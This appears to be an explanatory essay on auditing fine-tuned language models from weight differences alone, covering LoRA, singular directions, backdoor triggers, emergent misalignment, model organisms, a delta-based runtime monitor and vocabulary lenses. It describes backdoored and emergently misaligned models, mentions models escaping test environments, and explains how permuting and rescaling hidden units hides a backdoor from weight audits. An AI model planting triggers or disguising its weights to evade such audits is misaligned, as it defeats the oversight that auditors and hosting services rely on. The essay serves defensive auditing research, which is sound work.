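# Can weight differences alone support audits of fine-tuned language models?

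## Fine-tunes, weight deltas and what an audit must show

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to produce an output text. Developers set the weights by training, and many publish them for anyone to download. Other people then train a published model, called the base model, on their own examples to make a fine-tune, perhaps to improve its answers about tax law or change its tone. The base model may already work as a chat assistant. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the model repository Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Uploaders often keep their training data private, so people who download a fine-tune get the changed weights without a record of the data used to change them.

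Some fine-tunes are harmful, by design or by accident. To catch them, a hosting service or regulator could question each model and study its answers. It could also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and study only the difference, called the weight delta. The delta is attractive because anyone who has both sets of weights and knows which base model was used can compute it without the uploader's help or the training data. It is an open question whether the delta is enough to catch a harmful fine-tune without running the model, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as catching one.

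### Full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the starting weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. They note the drawback that ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each new task therefore requires a 350-gigabyte file.

Their remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the change:

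W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is one for every 128 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Together, B and A form a LoRA adapter, which people can share as a small separate file.

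The matrix B starts at zero, so the delta is exactly zero before training begins. The delta is BA multiplied by a constant, α/r, and an auditor who leaves out the constant will get the size of the change wrong. An uploader can add this scaled product to the base matrix and publish the sum, which saves computation when the model runs. The upload then looks just like a full fine-tune, but subtracting the base matrix recovers the low-rank product, apart from rounding error.

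Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight change a model needs to learn a new task is inherently low-rank, and found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. This is encouraging for auditors, because a change confined to a few directions should be easier to examine than one spread over thousands. But they measured how well the adapted models did their intended tasks, so their result shows that a low-rank change can be enough, not that every full fine-tune produces one.

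### Directions in a delta

Nobody can make sense of 131,072 numbers by looking at them, let alone 16 million. The usual first step is singular value decomposition. A weight matrix takes in one vector (a list of numbers) and gives out another, and the delta of that matrix does the same: multiply it by an input, and the result is the amount by which the matrix's output has changed for that input. The decomposition rewrites the delta as a sum of simple pieces,

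ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one input direction v, produces one output direction u, and does so with strength σ. The pieces come in order of strength.

For example, a delta with top row (0.3, 0.3) and bottom row (0, 0) maps the input (1, −1) to zero, because the two contributions in the top row cancel. It maps the length-one input (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.42, 0), since 0.3 × 1.414 ≈ 0.42, and no other input of length one produces a larger output. The whole delta can therefore be described by one input direction, (0.71, 0.71), one output direction, (1, 0), and one strength, 0.42. It is also a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with the column (1, 0) as B and the row (0.3, 0.3) as A.

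Real deltas have more pieces. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 per matrix, while a full fine-tune of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have 4,096. The directions u and v are the singular directions of the delta. The decomposition produces singular directions for any delta, whether it is random noise or a learned rule. The strength σ measures the response to an input of length one along v, even if no real text produces such an input. A piece with a large σ may therefore matter much less in use than one with a small σ.

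A direction's meaning depends on where in the model it sits. Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each token separately. The input-side matrices read from the residual stream: the query, key and value matrices in attention and, in many models, the "gate" and "up" matrices in the MLP. The output-side matrices, attention's output projection and the MLP's down-projection, write back to it. Roughly, a change on the input side alters what a layer responds to, and a change on the output side alters what it contributes when it responds. Researchers therefore choose matrices according to what they want to find. Zhong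 and Raghunathan decompose the output-side deltas to find new behaviours, while *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) searches the input-side deltas for the word that triggers a behaviour.

### Backdoors and emergent misalignment

That second search is for a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, give the toy example of an adapter that makes a model print "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained thousands of subtler ones. One makes the model Qwen3-8B mention basketball in its answers when the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is 432". With any other code, the model behaves like an ordinary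 assistant. The same design could make a model give instructions for making weapons.

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples openly asked for flawed code, say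 for teaching, so the code alone can't be the cause.

The uploader of a model with emergent misalignment may be honest and unaware of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a truthful account of the training data would probably not have warned anybody. An auditor can't rely on the size of the delta either, because other groups, whose work Betley and colleagues review, produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a specific trigger word.

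To test whether an audit method works, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*. Each is essentially a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and then used two kinds of further training to make the models resist confessing.

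Model organisms make it possible to score a method, but the scores probably overstate how well it works on real fine-tunes. Most organisms have one fault, which is the main thing they learned in fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues point out that real-world weight deltas are often more complex and change many behaviours at once.

### Reasons not to run the suspect

A weight-only audit never runs the model being audited. This seems like a strange limitation, since the auditor has the model and could test it on any prompt.

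One reason to audit weights alone is speed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running test inputs through every adapter is too slow for a repository that hosts thousands of them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a repository, but much less so for a regulator with a single important model to examine.

A better reason is that auditors may not know what triggers the hidden behavior. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible two-token triggers, and the model will look normal in any test that doesn't include the right one. When Goel and colleagues asked models with hidden topics twenty ordinary questions and had another language model guess the topic from the answers, the guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale in one comparison. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden calls to software tools, found that poisoned and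 clean models scored alike on standard evaluations.

Running an untrusted model is also risky, because an agent with access to tools can do damage even while the auditor watches. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites recent cases of language models escaping their testing environments as the motive for such audits. A sealed machine with no network or tools removes much of this danger, but also removes the conditions under which an agent's backdoor might activate.

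Published methods differ in how strictly they avoid running models. The strictest audits run no model and only do arithmetic on the delta. For example, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics for each adapter, including the share of its total strength that falls on the leading direction, and compare them with the values for 400 benign adapters. Looser audits run the base model, which the auditor already trusts, or a separate language model that reads weights. These still count as weight-only because they never run the fine-tuned model under audit. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* runs the base model on generic text, records each token's input vector at each layer, and multiplies those vectors by the delta to see which tokens the fine-tune has taught the layers to react to.

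Some methods described as reading weights also run the audited model. Goel and colleagues train an extra adapter on thousands of fine-tunes with known topics, attach it to the audited model, and prompt that model to describe what it learned. Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from the weight delta, but to detect a trigger in use they monitor the model's internal states as it processes text. Both results bear on how much information a delta contains, but neither is evidence that an auditor can extract that information without running the model.

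### Four verdicts

An audit may allow the auditor to flag the model as suspicious, describe what the fine-tune changed, name the trigger of a backdoor, or clear the model as harmless. In practice, an audit can achieve one of these without the others, but papers report success at one in language that can suggest the others.

An audit may flag a suspicious model, describe its new behaviour or find the trigger for that behaviour, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a frontier model called Astra, given only the printed weights, flagged a small language model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, but one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. Frontier models could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it did. The method of Goel and colleagues identifies hidden topics well (4.76 out of five in the comparison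 where twenty questions got 1.38), but when they retrained it to find a three-digit trigger code, it found the code in 0 of 100 test cases on each of five models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses one procedure to look for the new behaviour and another, which ranks every token in the vocabulary, to look for the trigger. An auditor could therefore find the trigger without knowing what it sets off. An obvious next step would be to try the trigger on the suspect model, if the auditor is willing to run it.

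Clearing a model is the hardest of the four, because an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a fault if one existed. On a held-out test, the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues caught 48 of 50 poisoned adapters and passed 49 of 50 clean ones. Those are good results for flagging, but every poisoned adapter in the test had a backdoor with one of two types of trigger, so a pass is no evidence about whether an adapter learned, for example, from insecure code. A hosting service faces this problem even if it issues no certificates, because it in effect clears every model it lets through.

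### The argument in six premises

The case for weight-only audits can now be put as a chain.

1. The base model and the delta together fix how the suspect's behaviour differs from the base model's.
2. An auditor can read the relevant part of that difference without running the suspect.
3. The auditor can calibrate the readings so that they separate harmful fine-tunes from benign ones.
4. The readings hold for large models and for broad fine-tunes that change many things at once.
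5. They survive an uploader who tries to conceal the change.
6. They are reliable enough for a hosting service or regulator to act on.

The full case needs all six premises, but weight readings may still be useful if one fails. If only the fifth fails, for instance, auditors could still use them to catch careless attackers and accidents, but the readings would lose most of their value for clearing a model from an untrusted source.

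The first premise is true by construction. The suspect's weights are the base model's weights plus the delta, because that is how the auditor got the delta. Whoever has both can rebuild the suspect, and with it every answer the suspect would give to every input, including inputs that contain a trigger nobody has found. For a single matrix and an input a, Zhong and Raghunathan write the point as an equation:

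W(suspect) a − W(base) a = ΔW a

This supposes that both models feed the matrix the same input. In practice the inputs drift apart after the first altered layer. If the suspect's version of the input is a′, the difference in output becomes

ΔW a′ + W(base)(a′ − a)

and the second term comes from changes in earlier layers, which the delta of this particular matrix does not contain. So the premise holds for the whole delta taken together with the whole base. It does not promise that an auditor can understand the change one matrix at a time. It also takes for granted that everything outside the weights stays the same, such as the way the software cuts text into tokens or the standing instructions that go with each prompt. An uploader who tampers with those can change a model's behaviour with a delta of zero.

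None of the other premises follows from the equation. It holds for both harmless and poisoned fine-tunes, so it doesn't help with calibration. *SilentCall* makes the same point about the size of the change: fine-tuning always moves the weights, so the useful question is whether they moved further than in a clean model trained with the same recipe and data, minus the poison. The researchers could train that clean model, but an outside auditor usually can't. The equation also takes the same form for a rank-1 adapter on a small model and a full fine-tune of an enormous one, though the second may be much harder to read. It still holds when someone disguises a delta, because the disguise only has to defeat the auditor's method. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues concede that their method assumes the uploader doesn't try to evade it. Finally, the equation is an identity and has no error rate,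 so it doesn't establish the reliability of methods for reading a delta, which all have one.

Goel and colleagues use an example to show why the second premise does not follow from the first. They describe a short computer program that scrambles its input with SHA-256, a standard function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the code can see what the program might output, but has no feasible way to work out which input produces "yes". They offer this as an analogy for their own failure to recover triggers, and they admit that it is partly speculation. Ordinary training may well store triggers in a form that is far easier to read than a hash, and the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* depends on this.

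## The same behaviour can be written in different weights

One problem with the second premise, that an auditor can read the delta, is that two models can differ in almost every weight and still give the same answer to every input. Subtracting one set of weights from the other then gives a large delta, even though the models behave identically.

### Swapping and rescaling hidden units

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer consists of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of the result to the layer's output. Consider a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the input weights are (1, 3) and the output weights are (2, 5), the network computes

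2·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(3x)

which is 2 + 15 = 17 when x is 1. Now swap the two units. The input weights become (3, 1) and the output weights (5, 2), so the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order and gives the same result for every x. But an auditor who subtracts the old weights from the new ones finds an input change of (2, −2) and an output change of (3, −3). The output change has a length of 4.24, not much less than the 5.39 of the original output weights.

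Suppose the uploader had also fine-tuned the network, raising the output weight of 5 to 5.1. Without the swap, the output delta is (0, 0.1), which correctly points to the second unit. With the swap, it is (3.1, −3). This delta still includes the fine-tuning change, but most of what the auditor sees is the difference between two units of the base model.

Ten hidden units can be arranged in more than three million orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Many current models have gated feed-forward layers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to keep the output of these layers unchanged, the rows of the gate and up matrices and the columns of the down-projection must be reordered in the same way. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes how to reorder whole attention heads, and the units inside each head, without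 changing what the layer computes.

Rescaling a unit's weights can also leave the output unchanged. ReLU(2x) equals 2·ReLU(x), so doubling the first unit's input weight to 2 and halving its output weight to 1 keeps the output at 17. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones again gives a nonzero difference for both. The same rescaling works between the up matrix and the down-projection in a gated layer.

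### Why an honest fine-tune stays in order

These symmetries are a serious problem when comparing models trained separately. Each training run starts from different random weights, so the third unit in one network has no particular relation to the third unit in another. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore had to match hidden units by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing networks.

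A fine-tune starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them in small steps, and nothing in ordinary training shuffles the units. Zhu and colleagues provide good evidence that fine-tuning preserves the order of the units. They took 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, paired up the most similar units of any two models, and measured how well the pairing agreed with the original order. This test identified all 69 pairs of related models. One of the fine-tunes, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2. The test needs only a strong overall agreement in order, so a few units could have changed position undetected. Still, an auditor of an ordinary fine-tune can probably subtract the base model's weights without worrying about permutation.

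A LoRA adapter published as a separate file allows even less shuffling, because users add it to a base model whose units are in a known order. Swapping two units makes a rank-one change to a matrix, like the (3, −3) above. A rank-16 adapter could make at most sixteen such swaps in a matrix, and would then have no capacity left for other changes. An uploader who wants to shuffle many units therefore has to publish a complete model.

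### Two adapters with one product

Adapters have an ambiguity of their own, in the factors B and A. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

In the simplest case all the matrices are single numbers, and 2 × 3 = 6 × 1, with G equal to 3. The two files contain different numbers but describe the same delta. An auditor can remove this difference by multiplying B by A first, though that would not remove a permutation of hidden units. A classifier trained directly on the stored factors may learn arbitrary details of how the delta was factored.

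Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning on LoRAs* how much the choice of G matters. They fine-tuned thousands of adapters and trained neural networks to predict facts about each adapter from its weights. One of these networks, GL-net, is designed so that G does not affect its predictions. It multiplies B on the left and A on the right by learned matrices, which shrinks their long sides to about 32, and then multiplies the two results together, so that G and its inverse cancel. On 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B, GL-net's predictions explained 98.7% of the variation in accuracy on a science exam, while those of a standard network given the raw factors explained 10.7%. On adapters that taught an image generator to draw particular celebrities, GL-net identified attributes of the celebrity 91.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raw factors.

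The accuracy result is less useful to an auditor than it looks. A third network, which received only the singular values (the strengths σ, without any directions), explained 98.3% of the variation. Singular values are identical for a delta and its negative, and the negative could ruin the model. The adapters had randomly chosen training settings, so the singular values probably indicated how strongly each adapter had been trained, which was enough to predict the score. An auditor's question is much closer to the second task, identifying which of 19 sources of exam questions an adapter had been trained on. The best network was right 62.5% of the time on this task, and the network with raw factors was right 51.6% of the time.

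Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity from the data instead of building it into the network. They convert every adapter to a standard form before any learning begins:

1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and of length one, and R_B is only r by r. Do the same for the transpose of A, which gives Q_A and R_A.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
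3. Take the singular value decomposition of M, and use Q_B and Q_A to carry its directions back to full size.

The result is exactly the singular value decomposition of BA, but it takes about a ninetieth of the computing time because W2T doesn't need to build the large matrix. Both 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 give a single piece of strength 6. Some ambiguity remains because u and v can flip sign together and directions of equal strength can rotate among themselves. W2T resolves this with a fixed convention, then passes the pieces to a transformer that makes the predictions.

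With 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, W2T's predictions of exam accuracy correlated with the true scores at 0.99, compared with 0.93 for GL-net and 0.92 for the best network on raw factors. When Han and colleagues removed the standard form but kept the rest of the design, performance on the celebrity task fell almost to the level of raw factors, so most of W2T's advantage comes from the standard form.

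But W2T did badly at recovering what a language adapter had learned. Han and colleagues trained each of 20,000 adapters on one short text and tested whether W2T could identify which of 28 emotions the text expressed. It scored 5.67 out of 100 on macro-F1, which counts rare emotions as much as common ones. That was better than every other method they compared, but still very low. The test is hard because a single text changes the weights only slightly. Even so, in both papers the quality of a language adapter was far easier to predict than its training data, and neither paper tested whether a network could tell harmful adapters from harmless ones. Han and colleagues also leave out adapters that an uploader has merged into the base model.

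### Products that ignore the order of units

For complete models, auditors could compare quantities that don't depend on the order of the hidden units. The simplest is the product of the output and input matrices. In the two-unit network it is 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17, and stays 17 after the swap and after the rescaling. Another is a Gram matrix, the product of a matrix with its own transpose. For the output weights this is 2² + 5² = 29, which stays the same after the swap but falls to 26 after the rescaling.

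Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the product to test whether two models share an ancestor. Products from independently trained models share a component along the identity matrix, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it and compare the remainder. On small GPT-2 models, the score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, and it did not change when they rearranged the weights without changing the function. It also correctly classified ten public models, three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated.

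This would let an auditor confirm which base model a shuffled upload came from, but it doesn't show what the fine-tune learned. The auditor could also subtract the base's product from the suspect's, though the product leaves out the nonlinear function and so loses information. Two ReLU units with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) compute the absolute value of x, yet their product is zero, the same as for a network that always outputs zero. Evasion is also possible, since Zhu and colleagues found ways to alter a related model so that it escaped an earlier ancestry test based on products of weight matrices.

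### A shuffled backdoor

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a test of how shuffling affects an audit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then permuted the hidden units behind every output-side matrix and rescaled them by powers of two, which computers can do without rounding error. The shuffled model computes exactly the same function, so it still has the backdoor.

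The weight readings turn the main singular directions of the output-side deltas into a ranked list of 72,558 words. The score is the rank of the highest-placed of five target words, such as "whale" and "ocean". The shuffle moved the top target word from rank 28 to rank 2,032 in the plain reading, and from rank 1 to rank 101 in the best reading, which corrects for what later layers do to a direction. The shuffle had no effect on methods that run the suspect model. Comparing the two models' outputs still put a target word at rank 1, and the best activation-based reading still put one at rank 2. This is expected because the shuffle happens inside each layer and doesn't change what the layer adds to the residual stream.

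Rank 101 may not be pure noise. If the five words had landed at random places in the list, the best of them would reach rank 101 or better less than 1% of the time. But the decoding step may favour some words whatever the delta contains, and the paper has no random baseline to rule this out. Either way, the signal is lost in practice, because an auditor who isn't already looking for whales would have to pick the word out from a hundred others. The result comes from one backdoor in one fairly small model, but the argument is general, so there is little reason to expect a different result in larger models.

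Zhong and Raghunathan concede that shuffling would evade their method too, but suggest that an auditor could notice it from the size of the weight difference. A thorough shuffle should indeed be obvious by that measure. In a matrix with 10,000 hidden units of similar length and unrelated directions, swapping a single pair changes the matrix by about 2% of its total size. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that an entire fine-tune typically changes the weights by between 0.1% and 1%, with an image model as their example.

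Scrambling the weights does not prove bad intent, however. Guo and colleagues study uploaders who do it to stop other people from merging their model with others, which means adding several deltas to one base. A hosting service that noticed the scrambling would know that the delta was unreadable, but not whether the model was harmful.

### Matching the units back to the base

The auditor can try to undo the shuffle. In the two-unit example, the suspect's first unit has an input weight of 3, the same as the base's second unit, so the auditor moves it back to second place. The output delta is then (0, 0.1) again.

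Guo and colleagues do this at scale to break the protection against merging. They compare every hidden unit in the scrambled model with every unit in the base, measuring how closely their input weights point in the same direction. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They prove that this pairing is exactly right if fine-tuning changed the matrix by less than half the distance between the base matrix and its nearest reordering. This condition is demanding, since two nearly identical units anywhere in the layer would violate it, but matching can succeed even when it isn't met. In one experiment, a merged image model averaged 67.2% over eight tasks. One form of scrambling, which permuted feed-forward units and rescaled attention, cut this to 5.5%, and the attack restored it to 66.4%.

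This is encouraging for permuted feed-forward units. Rescaling need not prevent the matching, because it does not change the direction of a unit's input weights. The auditor would still have to estimate each scale factor and divide it out, and any error in the estimate would appear as a false change in the delta.

Guo and colleagues' method for attention is much less suitable for an audit. It finds the matrix T that brings the scrambled weights closest to the base, and they prove that the error in the recovered weights is no larger than the fine-tune's own change. That guarantee is fine for merging but useless for reading a delta, because replacing the suspect with the base model would also satisfy it. If the scrambled matrix is square and invertible, the best T reproduces the base exactly and erases everything the fine-tune did. An auditor would need a narrower repair that allows only reorderings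 and rescalings, such as the head-by-head matching in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test survives shuffling, but it matches units by their activations, so an auditor would have to run at least part of the suspect model.

Nobody appears to have tried the repair in an audit, by shuffling a backdoored model, matching its units back to the base and then reading the delta. The whale experiment compares the shuffled model with the base without matching their units first. Extending it would take little work, since the backdoored models and the code are public. I expect matching to recover most of the lost signal in feed-forward layers, because a typical fine-tune changes each unit only slightly. An uploader who expects the repair could train the weights further from the base, and Guo and colleagues found that doing so in the attention layers defeated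 their own attack.

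## Reading the main directions of a delta

Once the suspect model's hidden units are in the same order as the base model's, an auditor can subtract the base weights from the suspect weights and look for the directions of largest change. Most methods begin with the output-side matrices, because anything new that a layer adds to the residual stream has to pass through them.

### What a singular direction records

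Take the down-projection of one feed-forward layer. Its input is a list of numbers, m, which gives the activity of each hidden unit on the current token. Its output is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The formula in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* for the fine-tune's extra contribution is

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

Here v is a pattern over the hidden units, and v·m measures how well the current activity matches it. The layer then writes the direction u in proportion to both the match and the strength σ.

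Suppose a layer has three hidden units, v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and σ is 0.5. A token that activates the units at (2, 1, 5) has a match of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the layer adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of u to the residual stream. A token with activity (4, −3, 5) has a match of zero, so the layer adds no u. The auditor decomposes the delta of this matrix, keeps the few pieces with the largest σ, and does the same for the attention output matrix and for every other layer.

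There is some reason to expect the main directions to be meaningful. A plain gradient step on one token changes a matrix by a multiple of g mᵀ, where m is the matrix's input and g is the change in its output that would reduce the error. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if m stays the same, any number of these steps add up to a rank-one change. A backdoor comes fairly close to this case, because the same trigger leads to the same behaviour in every poisoned example. In real training, however, thousands of different tokens contribute to the sum, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's step separately, so the change from a single token is no longer exactly a product of two vectors.

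The decomposition can also blend two behaviours. For example, a fine-tune might learn two behaviours that respond to unrelated patterns of hidden units and write the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) with equal strength. The singular directions of a matrix must be perpendicular, and these two are not, so the decomposition returns two other directions that match neither of them. The strongest is (0.92, 0.38), halfway between the learned directions, with a strength of 1.31, and the second is (−0.38, 0.92), with a strength of 0.54.

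### A monitor built from weight directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (ICLR 2026) use the directions to monitor a model as it runs. They take the 20 strongest written directions from each of a layer's two output-side matrices, or 40 per layer, and leave out the last three layers. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 1,160 directions. Selecting them doesn't require running the suspect model.

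The monitor does run the suspect model, on about 45,000 ordinary conversations, and measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the residual stream at every token. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.) It records the lowest and highest value for each direction, then flags any later input that produces a value outside that direction's range.

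Zhong and Raghunathan derive an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm. If n conversations are all of the same kind, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were much lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new extremes on several directions at once.

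The monitor was tested on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, and on three models whose developers had trained them to "unlearn" a subject. For those three, the monitor had to catch questions about the unlearned subject.

| Fine-tune | Inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four of the five types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with three alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
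| Full fine-tunes, one trigger or two required together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tunes, either of two triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

These are strong results for backdoors, although the paper's headline range of 93% to 100% omits one result of 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in ordinary conversation. But when they trained a new model with rare trigger words, the monitor still caught only 69.7%. The quality of the fine-tuning data also seems to matter. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, was incoherent, and the monitor caught only 56% of inputs for one type of backdoor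 that it later caught every time.

The backdoors in the full fine-tunes started working at around step 250 of training, but the monitor flagged every single-word trigger at step 100. At that point it was detecting that the model was learning to treat the word differently, before there was a working backdoor to detect.

For an audit, the larger problem is that the monitor classifies inputs rather than models. The false alarm rates come from ordinary prompts given to models with known faults, so they don't indicate how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that when they use the method to explore an unfamiliar model, it can't find a backdoor unless the trigger appears in the conversations.

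The steering experiments, which remove a direction from the residual stream while the model runs, give better evidence that the directions matter. One of the unlearned models had been trained to produce nonsense when asked for harmful content. Starting its answer with a compliant sentence never made it comply, but combining the same opening with steering did 82% of the time. On the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, steering recovered 77% of the lost test performance, though with settings that raised false alarms to 8.5%. Steering failed on the Harry Potter model, which named R.L. Stine as the author. The monitor had caught 91% of questions about the books, so a direction can be useful for detecting a change even when steering with it doesn't reverse the change.

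### Labelling directions in commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three widely used chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their base models. They ran a million conversations through each chat model. For each direction, they had GPT-5.1 summarise ten conversations with very high similarity and ten with very low similarity, using at most ten words for each group.

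Some of the labels led to findings that other evidence supported. Emoji appeared in 26 labels for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels correctly singled out Qwen but didn't reveal the difference between OLMo and Llama. All three models also had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled OLMo's public training data and found that about 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney.

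The absence of a direction for a subject is harder to interpret. Political content made up 3.7% of one OLMo dataset, a far larger share than Midjourney content, but no OLMo label mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but an auditor who finds no direction for a subject still can't tell whether fine-tuning left the model's behaviour on it unchanged or the method missed the change.

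Many labels describe format, such as words cut off in the middle, closing punctuation or the start of a numbered list. This may be partly due to the labelling. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations that GPT-5.1 read were about Chinese political doctrine, including the one with the lowest similarity of all. The rest covered programming, translation and a Japanese menu. The label was "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments", with no mention of politics. Either the direction concerns sentence boundaries, or it combines several functions that a short label can't describe.

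### Turning a direction into words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* avoids the need for conversations by translating the written directions directly into vocabulary. A transformer's last step is to multiply the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to a direction from an earlier layer:

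scores = W_U norm(u)

where norm is the model's final rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that u would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Since u and v can flip sign together, the auditor has to decode both u and −u.

The researchers keep four directions from each output-side matrix. With two matrices per layer and two signs, this gives 16 ranked lists of tokens for every layer. They take each token's best rank r within a layer, give it 1/(60 + r) points, and add up the points over 24 layers. A token ranked eleventh in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, far more than a token that ranks first in one layer (1/61, or 0.016) and very low in the others.

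The logit lens can mislead because later layers may transform a direction before it reaches the unembedding. Suppose the unembedding row for "whale" is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for "the" is (0.2, 0.8). The direction (0, 1) scores 0.1 for "whale" and 0.8 for "the", so the logit lens associates it with "the". But if the later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), the direction actually promotes "whale".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), corrects for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. To fit the lens, researchers run the model on ordinary text, compute the Jacobian from a given layer to the final one at many tokens, and average these into a single matrix J for that layer. The auditor then decodes Ju instead of u. Fitting takes the most computation,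 but it is needed only once for each base model, and the *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for specific models.

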